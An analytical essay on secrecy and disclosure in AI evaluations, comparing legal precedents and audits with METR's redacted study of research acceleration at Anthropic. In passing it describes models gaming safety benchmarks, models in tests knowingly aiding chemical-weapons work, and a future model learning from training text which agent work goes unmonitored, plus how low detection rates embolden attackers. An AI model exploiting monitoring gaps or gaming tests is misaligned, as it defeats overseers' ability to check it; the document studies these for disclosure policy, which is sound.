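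The companies also argued that disclosure would make it harder for the government to get information of the same quality in future. The agency replied that it, not Sikorsky, should judge this. An AI evaluator could reasonably give the same reply, since a developer has an interest in exaggerating how likely it is to withdraw access. But Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney accepted that they had been required to supply the information. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the D.C. Circuit had ruled that information supplied voluntarily was confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. Access to frontier models is often voluntary, so a developer could argue that this more generous rule is the better comparison.

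The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm requirement in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money individual shops took through SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Justia's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018) summarises the appeals court's ruling for the newspaper, which found that the annual totals were too general to give rivals much insight into a shop's finances and that there was no meaningful evidence that retailers would leave the programme. A threat to leave would not have been very credible, since SNAP brings shops paying customers, but an AI developer gives up much less by turning an evaluator away.

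The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), it held that commercial or financial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Food and Drug Law Institute's analysis, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), explains that the majority rejected the framework lower courts had built on *National Parks* and *Critical Mass*.

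The decision removed the requirement to show harm, which courts had used to reject claims based on embarrassment. Embarrassment is still not itself a reason for secrecy, but a company's claim no longer fails because bad publicity is the only harm it would suffer. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) quotes him as saying that release must do more than "simply embarrass the information's owner". A brief described in The Media Institute's *Requirement to Meet FOIA Foreseeable Harm Standard for Withholding Records* (2019) had argued that letting agencies withhold records over "negative publicity" conflicts with a "foreseeable harm" standard that Congress added to the Act in 2016.

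The older cases are a better guide for AI evaluations because, under a rule like the one in *Argus Leader*, a developer could make almost any fact it supplied confidential by keeping it private and having the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement. Even that rule might not protect the evaluator's own conclusions, because Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from someone outside the government. The Defense Department conceded this point about its inspectors' reports in the Sikorsky case, so the court did not have to decide it.

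### *United States v. Reynolds*

A reviewer who cannot read the disputed passage has to rely on the word of the party that wants it kept secret. The best-known American example began on October 6, 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment had an engine fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

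The Air Force's first reason for refusing was to protect accident investigations, not military secrets. The Third Circuit's *Reynolds v. United States* (1951) quotes a letter in which the Secretary of the Air Force argued that accident reports had to stay internal so that investigators could collect all the relevant information. His formal claim, filed two weeks later, added that witnesses would speak less freely if their statements became public. The warning that developers will stop giving access is much the same argument. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for accident reports of this kind in another case in 1984.

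In his formal claim, the Secretary also raised national security. The plane had been carrying confidential equipment on a confidential mission, and he objected to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

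The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide whether they were privileged. When it refused, he treated the government's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. The appeals court upheld his decision and warned that it was "but a small step" from the privilege the government claimed to one that covered records "merely because they might prove embarrassing to government officers".

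In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a court had to accept a secrecy claim if the circumstances showed a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needed the evidence, the further the court should probe the claim, but no need could override it once the court was satisfied that military secrets were at stake. The justices inferred the danger from the purpose of the flight. They doubted the widows' need for the evidence because the widows could have questioned the survivors, and they upheld the claim without reading the report.

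They also observed that nothing suggested the electronic equipment had caused the crash. The Court concluded from this that the widows could prove their case without any secrets. It was also a reason to think that the Air Force could have released most of its findings about the cause. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, learned online that the government had declassified records of military air accidents, and she ordered the ones about this crash. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, says the accident report showed that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew caused the crash, and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. An article in the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, uses the phrase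 "appalling negligence". The report mentioned the secret equipment but did not describe it. It also named the electronics squadron that ran the project and disclosed that the project needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

Loether and other relatives sued, arguing that officials had lied about the report and so pushed the widows into accepting less than their case was worth. The Third Circuit rejected their claim in *Herring v. United States of America* (2005). To reopen a judgment after half a century, they had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was directed at the court and deceived it. Because they accused the officials of lying under oath, they first had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as truthful.

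The case depended on what "its" meant in the phrase "its operation or performance". If it meant the airplane's, the Secretary had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29 as well as for the electronic equipment, and the report did discuss those workings. The court found this reading more natural. The widows' own lawyers had also read the sentence this way in the 1950s, since they inserted "the airplane's" after "its" when they quoted it to the Supreme Court.

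The appeals court did not have to decide whether release would have endangered anyone. It remarked that judges could hardly know which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. According to the Department of Justice's brief *Herring v. United States*, the trial court had gone further, finding that details of the B-29's faults and their remedies could have compromised national security in the wrong hands. But Gorsuch wrote in his 2022 dissent that the report contained "no state secrets—only convincing proof of governmental negligence".

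The record doesn't settle what the officials intended. The government's brief in *Herring* points out that its lawyers in *Reynolds* gave military secrets only a few pages of their Supreme Court brief and relied mainly on a much broader power to withhold documents. This is some evidence against the theory that officials invented a secret to win. But officials can exaggerate a danger without inventing one, and a vague claim makes exaggeration easy and hard to prove. The Secretary's sentence was broad enough to cover nearly everything about the flight, so the families could not show that it was false.

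The Air Force might have avoided the dispute by separating the secret parts of the report from the rest. Justice Elena Kagan proposed a similar separation in the 2022 case, where a Guantánamo Bay detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his earlier treatment at a secret prison. She agreed that the prison's location was a state secret, but the government had already declassified the treatment of detainees, so she would have let the contractors describe it without revealing the location. The majority dismissed the suit instead. In *Reynolds*, the Air Force could have blacked out the mission and the equipment and given the widows the account of the human errors. If the trial court in 2004 was right about the engine faults, they would have been harder to separate, because details that might have helped the Soviet Union were also part of the evidence of negligence.

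## Commercial secrets and private test contents as separate reasons to withhold

Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney won their appeal because the embarrassing inspection reports also seemed to contain details that rivals could use in their own factories. AI developers have commercial secrets too, and an evaluator who works inside a company for weeks will learn some of them. Evaluators also need to keep the contents of their own tests private. Neither kind of secret has to be dangerous or embarrassing, so a reviewer who sorts every disputed passage into security-sensitive detail or reputationally damaging results will misclassify both. The reviewer will treat business plans as a public danger, or a fair request for privacy as an attempt to hide bad news.

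### What competitors could use

A commercial secret is information whose release would help the developer's competitors, and, as in the Sikorsky case, the help has to come from using the information. For example, a rival that learns how the developer halved the cost of training a model can build its own model more cheaply, even if customers' opinion of the developer doesn't change.

Compute, the processing power that goes into a model, is one such secret. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total from a company's data centres, but the split between stages of training would show rivals where the company expects the best returns. Training methods are also valuable, including failed ones, since a rival that knows what failed can avoid repeating it. A rival that knows when the next model will be ready, or what is delaying it, can time its own launch accordingly.

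The pace of research is an awkward case because companies also advertise it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Tom's Hardware reported results from an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A competitor can learn from these figures that Anthropic's research has sped up, but not much about how to speed up its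 own.

Developers have a fair claim to keep their methods private. Good methods are easy to copy once someone has spent the money to develop them, which is partly why trade secret law exists, and a company that expected an evaluation to expose its methods would not give evaluators access. But commercial secrecy protects one company, so it is a weaker reason to withhold information than danger to the public. It is also no reason to withhold information from people who don't compete with the developer and don't pass secrets to its competitors.

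### Test questions that models could learn

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a later model may train on them and then more or less recall the answers. Researchers call this test contamination. It raises the model's score without improving the ability the testers wanted to measure.

In the invented evaluation, a model broke into 35% of 60 simulated networks. Suppose the evaluator publishes 20 of the networks with their solutions, and a later model trains on them. The new model breaks into 18 of the 20 published networks and 14 of the 40 private ones, for a total of 32 out of 60, or 53%. On the private networks, which it has not seen, it still scores 35%. Without those networks, the evaluator would have reported a large improvement that had not happened.

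Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that has trained on a test of honesty may learn to recognise the test's situations and behave well in those. Cotra makes a similar complaint about the alignment benchmarks companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

A developer can contaminate a test without meaning to cheat. Its software may collect a forum post that discusses the answers, or a transcript that an evaluator published as evidence. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove them, but this fails if somebody copies the questions without the string.

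Evaluators have to keep test contents from developers, including the one whose model they are testing. This means the evaluator asks for the redaction, which is usually the developer's role. Test contents are harder to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer may be able to record every question the evaluator sends.

A harmless mathematics question can still need to be kept out of training data, while a question about a pathogen may need to be kept private both for that reason and because it is dangerous. Once the evaluator retires a test, it can publish the harmless questions so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. The score doesn't reveal the questions, so the evaluator can publish it immediately, and test contamination is never a good reason to withhold it.

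### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Commercial secrecy had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

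METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of two or three full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside the company, finishing in late October, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's list of what it received, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic turned down some requests for data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

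METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

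Anthropic received the unredacted text on October 22, two weeks before publication, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. METR opened the published version with a redaction statement that describes what kind of material is missing, who removed it and whether it mattered. A later table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This section sets out the missing material, as described by Bot Mutiny, Radar Digital and Faisal, beside the related conclusions.

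| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate | Key intermediate measures from training, and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Detailed estimates of AI's contribution |
| What could slow it down? | No clear bottleneck | Analysis of possible bottlenecks |
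| What happens next? | Progress could accelerate further | Forecasts for future models |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible for most of the right-hand column. A rival could compare the training measures with its own to see where it is behind, and an analysis of bottlenecks would help it decide what to fix first. It is less convincing as a reason for redacting the estimates of AI's contribution, because Anthropic had already let METR publish the approximate share.

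The published conclusions are some evidence that Anthropic was not mainly trying to avoid embarrassment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported his call alongside the finding that Anthropic's own development was accelerating. A company that wanted to hide awkward findings would have withheld that one first. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress can please investors as much as it worries regulators.

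A change of plan partway through the study is harder to classify. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Disclosing the division could help a rival plan its own spending, or embarrass Anthropic if safety's share was small. The check was dropped before METR had reached a conclusion that could be published or redacted, so the public can't tell which concern mattered.

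Readers can judge only part of METR's evidence, and that part is not strong enough to establish the conclusion. METR's estimate from the benchmark index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Someone who saw only these numbers could reasonably believe that the acceleration was slight. METR was more confident partly because of evidence it could not show.

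### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued that risk report in August, and METR had read both the public version and a private one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

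According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this compares the speed of research with and without AI's help. METR's later estimate instead compares recent progress with earlier progress.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

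Secrecy doesn't explain the difference well. Learning that the speed-up was 1.97 rather than, say, 1.6 would not help a competitor achieve it. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording from METR's review in November but didn't, which suggests it no longer considered the wording secret, if it ever had.

Rounding explains more. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, 1.97, and Anthropic had some reason to describe the figure as below two because it believed the estimate was probably too high. But someone rounding 1.97 would normally write "about two", and readers told only that the number has not reached two may imagine 1.3 or 1.5.

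The best explanation is how Anthropic presented its estimate. The company told the public which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, but not how close it was or that the company itself thought the true figure might be higher. The public version did acknowledge growing uncertainty about the risks. METR, as quoted by Chan and Huamani, concluded that this version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. A writer concerned with a threshold could easily report which side of it a number falls on and forget that readers also want to know how close it is.

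Earlier in the year, METR had found a different problem with a summary. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The company had instead summarised private surveys and test results. Readers of the summary would have seen no redactions to make them suspicious and could not have found the mistake.

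### Whether helping rivals is a security harm

Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions could be purely commercial, since any company would rather not help its competitors. But Anthropic also believes that AI progress may become dangerously fast. If so, information that speeds up other developers might endanger everyone and count as security-sensitive. In full, the argument would be:

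1. The withheld evidence would help other developers improve their models sooner than they otherwise would.
2. Developers and governments would then have less time to make those models safe and prepare for them.
3. With less time, serious harm to third parties would become more likely.
4. Publishing the evidence would not reduce the danger by at least as much in other ways, such as by helping governments to act.
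5. Publishing it would therefore raise the chance of harm to third parties, which makes it security-sensitive.

Amodei's September essay supports the second and third steps. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors could, if unchecked, "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". METR was also concerned that the acceleration could compound as better models help to build better ones. If they are right, publishing a training trick that saves every developer three months would help the industry but also add to this risk.

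Lost time can matter more when developers are competing. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend four of those months testing a model. If it publishes a method that brings the rivals four months closer, it has only two months for testing before they catch up. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause only if other leading companies verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would only change who leads. A company that thinks this way will take fewer precautions when its rivals are close behind. A developer also cannot take back a method once it has published it.

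The argument is weaker where rivals would soon have found the same thing. Researchers change employers, and several companies work on the same problems with similar tools. The argument also depends on the type of evidence. A training recipe could save a competitor months, whereas an estimate of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved would show that the improvement was possible but not how to make it. Such an estimate could still encourage rivals, as in Bostrom's example of the nuclear bomb, but Anthropic's published claims about its speed already do.

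It is also odd for Anthropic to make this argument. If faster progress endangers the public, so does the company's own research, at about twice the old rate. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than its competitors, but the public would need evidence to believe this. The argument could still be right, just as a speeding driver can be right that other people should slow down. But the company has a strong interest in describing its lead as a safety measure, so a reviewer should not simply accept that description.

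The fourth step is the hardest to defend. Governments may slow dangerous research if they can see how fast it is going, and Amodei has himself proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Regulators could not enforce such a limit without measuring the speed, probably with some of the measures Anthropic removed from METR's report. Regulators could receive those measures in confidence, which would keep the information from rivals, but then voters and outside scientists could not check whether the limit was sensible.

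Taken broadly, the argument would also turn nearly every commercial secret in the industry into a security secret. A cheaper way to cool a data centre or a good method for hiring engineers would also help competitors train models. A reviewer should treat information that helps rivals as a commercial secret by default, and as security-sensitive only if the developer can explain how a particular passage would make a specific danger arrive sooner. A new method that would save rivals many months might qualify, but a ratio or a rough forecast probably would not.

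### Evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing evidence as well as conclusions because she thinks the current science is weak. Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, she argues, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to make many difficult judgments. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but Cotra thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

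METR's study of Anthropic shows why she draws that distinction. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff did not all agree on the result. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all this, and there is no reason to doubt its honesty. But when even honest experts disagree about ambiguous evidence, outsiders would especially like to check their reasoning.

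Anthropic gives two general reasons for withholding information: some would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. These are separate objections. An attacker could use a description of the gaps in a company's monitoring, but would gain little from learning how quickly its benchmark scores had risen. For METR's study, Anthropic gave only the commercial reason. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued, according to Brinsa, that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

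Cotra explains that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so publication is the main way they learn from one another. Her proposal works best for studies of safety practices. If evaluators describe how a company monitors its models, the details that convince readers also help rivals monitor their own, and the evaluators can leave out the few that would help someone evade it. In a study of research speed, much of the convincing evidence concerns what makes the research fast, so Anthropic has the best commercial reason to remove the passages that Cotra would most like to publish.

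METR's more open reports also leave some things out. When it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic study can't interpret it that well, and METR said they had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

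Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. That seems right for a first study of this depth. The public learned something important from the conclusions, and Anthropic might well have refused access on stricter terms. The arrangement would be less satisfactory if governments began to base rules on such studies, because the people bound by the rules couldn't examine the reasons for them.

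### The British committee's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the unredacted report by December 4. According to Faisal, he also wanted to know the basis for each redaction, and the committee was willing to see the missing material in another form. The request was part of an inquiry into the adoption, safety and governance of AI.

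Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline, in a letter from White, the head of its UK and Ireland business (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She described the redacted information as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not claim that showing the material to the committee would endanger anyone. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

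Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said it could still be shown privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI developers. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

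Byrne's argument is stronger. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so it can't use the information as a competitor would, and Anthropic had already shown it to outsiders at METR. The serious worry is a leak, since METR has elaborate procedures for keeping secrets, while a committee has members from rival parties and staff who may never have handled training data. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the missing passages under supervision without taking copies, much as the World Health Organization did with the bird flu papers.

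## When an unfavourable conclusion is itself sensitive

For most findings, evaluators can publish the conclusions and withhold the hazardous details. In the invented evaluation of a model that breaks into networks, they would publish the 35% score and withhold the wording that defeated the model's refusals. But sometimes a conclusion is itself useful to attackers. It hardly ever explains how to carry out an attack, but it may help them choose a target or decide when to strike.

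Three more invented findings strain the rule.

| Finding | Where to act | How to act | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model helps novices with a dangerous task | With that model | Nothing | Before the developer tightens its safeguards |
| A safeguard still in use detects 5% of attempts | Against that product | No technique, but repeated attempts are fairly safe | Before the developer repairs it |
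| Several harmless results together show that monitoring is weak at weekends | Against that product | Nothing | At weekends |

A reviewer who thinks an unfavourable conclusion is too dangerous to publish as it stands can reword it, delay its publication or give a coarser number instead of suppressing it. These changes may remove the danger and keep most of the information.

### A headline about a named model

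The first finding is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it teaches no method but draws attention to a tool. Axios ran a real headline of this kind in February 2026, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*. The underlying finding was milder. In certain tests in which two Claude models operated a computer, they had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons and other crimes "in small ways". Anthropic called the risk it was assessing low but not negligible. The headline left out these qualifications, and an evaluator who words a conclusion carefully should expect most people to see a shorter and more alarming version.

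The earlier formula for expected harm counted people who would try to use a passage. A headline can also create attackers, or move existing ones to a better tool:

extra successful attacks = A × p + S × (p − q)

A is the number of people who attempt an attack only because of the headline, and S is the number who switch to the named model from something else. The chance of success is p with the named model and q with whatever the switchers would otherwise have used. As an invented example, suppose the headline attracts 2 newcomers and 10 switchers, p is 3% and q is 2%. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then 2 × 0.03 + 10 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.16.

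Now suppose that 200 people were already misusing the model, and that the bad publicity leads the developer to strengthen its safeguards, which lowers each person's chance of success from 3% to 2%. That prevents two attacks, about twelve times as many as the headline causes. This is a reason to publish only if a private warning would not have led to the same repair. It also doesn't apply to a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since nobody can strengthen the safeguards on those copies.

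Good estimates of A and S would be very hard to get. Most would-be attackers have presumably heard of the popular chatbots, so naming one of those probably draws few attackers to it. Naming an obscure model with unusually weak safeguards could draw many more.

If the reviewer replaces the model's name with "a leading model", that model's customers will miss the warning and its rivals will also come under suspicion. Giving a less precise number does little, because the name and the crime attract the attention. Describing the task broadly and leaving out the step where the model helped most is more useful. A short delay also helps if the developer uses it to tighten its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude, some of them biological, only after the company had disrupted them.

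### A low detection rate for a safeguard in use

Publishing a low detection rate can remove a deterrent. If a safeguard detects each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all go undetected is (1 − d)ⁿ. An attacker who needs ten attempts and thinks the safeguard detects half of them would estimate the chance of escaping detection at about one in a thousand. If a report reveals that the true rate is 5%, that estimate rises to about 60%. The attacker has learned no new technique but has less reason to fear making repeated attempts.

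A coarser number works well here. If the evaluator reports that the safeguard detects "fewer than half" of attempts, an attacker can't rule out a rate of 49%, so making ten attempts still looks very risky. Customers learn that they should not rely on the safeguard, which is most of what they need. But they don't learn how bad it is, and a developer whose safeguard detects only 5% of attempts would much prefer "fewer than half" to the real figure. The evaluator can address this by publishing the exact figure after the safeguard is repaired.

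Delaying publication works if the developer can repair the safeguard soon. The delay needs a deadline, because otherwise the developer could keep the finding unpublished by never making the repair. When the deadline passes, the evaluator can publish the coarse version of the finding so that customers can protect themselves.

Anthropic took roughly this approach to weaknesses in its own monitoring in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company admitted that it did not monitor all of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withheld the specifics to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The concern about training data suggests an unusual kind of attacker, a future model that might learn from its training text which work is not monitored.

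The same report lists ten measures that protect the company's model weights and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Readers learn that more than half of the measures have limits, but a thief gains little from this, since a competent thief would already assume that some do.

### Harmless results that add up

Suppose an evaluator stages 700 simulated attacks on a developer's systems, and the monitoring team catches 560, or 80%. The evaluator also reports that 500 of the attacks took place on weekdays and that the team caught 490 of those, or 98%. Neither result looks alarming, but anyone can subtract the weekday figures from the totals and find that the team caught only 70 of the 200 weekend attacks, or 35%.

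The American classification order, Executive Order 13526, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must itself meet the order's standard for classification.

Both conditions help a release reviewer. Almost any fact might be dangerous when combined with another, so a developer that warns vaguely about "piecing things together" could object to a whole report. If the developer names the items and the inference, the reviewer can check the claim, in this case by subtraction.

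Rounding the numbers wouldn't hide the weekend gap. If the report says that the team caught "about 80%" of all attacks and "nearly all" of those on weekdays, readers can still infer that attacks are more likely to succeed on weekends. Removing the weekday result does help, unless the developer has published it elsewhere, so the reviewer has to check what else the developer has published. Delaying the result until the developer has hired weekend staff is better still, because the weekend gap is also the most important thing the evaluator found. In the meantime, the report can say that the monitoring is uneven and that the developer is working on it.

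### Airport checkpoints

Disputes over secrecy in American airport security have involved both details and conclusions. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers, and the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security, audits it. John Roth, who became inspector general in 2014, fought TSA over one set of secrecy markings and defended the agency over another.

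In July 2014, Roth's office sent the department a draft audit of computer systems at New York's JFK airport. TSA returned it in October with several passages marked as Sensitive Security Information, which the law keeps out of public reports. Roth told Congress in *Transparency at TSA* (2017) that he challenged the markings twice. The same TSA office that had applied them eventually turned him down. He published the redacted audit in January 2015 with a press release, *IG Protests TSA’s Edits of Audit Report* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015), which called the markings an abuse.

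TSA maintained that all the marked information was too sensitive to release, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015). Yet most of the faults in the audit concerned the climate in computer rooms and missing fire protection. TSA also blacked out the total number of vulnerabilities and their seriousness, as The Washington Times (2015) reported, though a total doesn't show where any fault is. Roth feared that officials had used the marking to "conceal negative information", according to the newspaper.

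Roth's best evidence was that his office had already published similar passages about airports in Dallas and Atlanta without redaction. In another draft, TSA tried to remove a sentence saying that passengers in the expedited lane could keep their shoes on. TSA backed down when his staff pointed out that the same information was on its own website.

In a later dispute, in 2016, TSA offered one sensible rule when it told Roth's office that information about deficiencies more than three years old need not be redacted. But it still kept some redactions of information the office had already published.

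The other dispute began with a leak. On June 1, 2015, ABC News's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover auditors tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, would not confirm the number and said that publicising the classified results was "not appropriate or prudent" (TheBlaze, *Homeland Security Secretary Responds Forcefully After Details of Alarming TSA Report*, 2015). At a U.S. Senate hearing, the committee's chairman also regretted the leak and warned colleagues against giving enemies useful information.

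The government's case for secrecy was much stronger than at JFK, and Roth accepted it. In November 2015 he testified that the agency "justifiably" classified the test results, any trends or comparisons drawn from them, and the specific vulnerabilities (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). The checkpoints were a safeguard in daily use at about 450 airports. A terrorist who had assumed that screeners catch most weapons would have learned that they caught 3 out of 70. Comparisons between airports could have shown which ones had the weakest screening.

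Roth still told the public a good deal. He said that the results were "disappointing and troubling", that his auditors had tested eight airports and found much the same at each, and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. He reworded the finding instead of giving a number, in terms an ordinary passenger could understand. But his wording was vague enough to fit a failure rate of 30%, which would have been a much smaller scandal.

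After the leak, Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered retraining, according to GBH's *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015). Two years later, ABC News credited its own report with major changes, including a new training academy. But Johnson had demanded a plan of action within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, and his department told ABC when the story ran that several fixes were already in place. The leak probably did more to hold someone accountable for the failures than to start the repairs. No known attack used the leaked number, but attacks on American flights are so rare that this is weak evidence that the leak was harmless.

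Waiting for a complete repair would have kept the number secret for years. The department retested checkpoints in 2017 and again classified the results. International Airport Review cites a source who estimated that about 80% of those tests failed.

Secrecy can also stop a repair. After undercover tests in 2025, the department later restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The auditors had questioned whether the screening technology was ready for a popular new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. In February 2026, the inspector general told TSA's leaders in a letter that his office had been unable to discuss the project properly with the agency since September 2025. Kristi Noem, then secretary, told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general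 wrote in a March 2026 memo that he had received no evidence of this.

His office has nevertheless published some harsh conclusions about TSA. In October 2026, *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported an audit of weaknesses that could let an attacker into the agency's networks. The same month, the office released a summary of its facial recognition findings, which *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) describes as showing that TSA does not properly protect passengers' data. Both conclusions are at least as unflattering as anything TSA blacked out in the JFK audit.

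### The Pentagon's controlled edition

The Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, used to publish its whole annual report. In January 2022 it issued two editions. The fuller one was marked "controlled unclassified information" and was only for Congress and government staff. The office's acting head had said this would protect information "that shouldn't wind up in our adversary's hands".

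The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained and released the controlled edition. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial ‘controlled’ tester report* (2022) compared the two versions of the section on the F-35 fighter. The public version left out the number of known deficiencies, most of the figures on how many aircraft were ready to fly, and a list of the plane's weapons that anyone could find with a web search. Earlier public reports had included most of these kinds of information.

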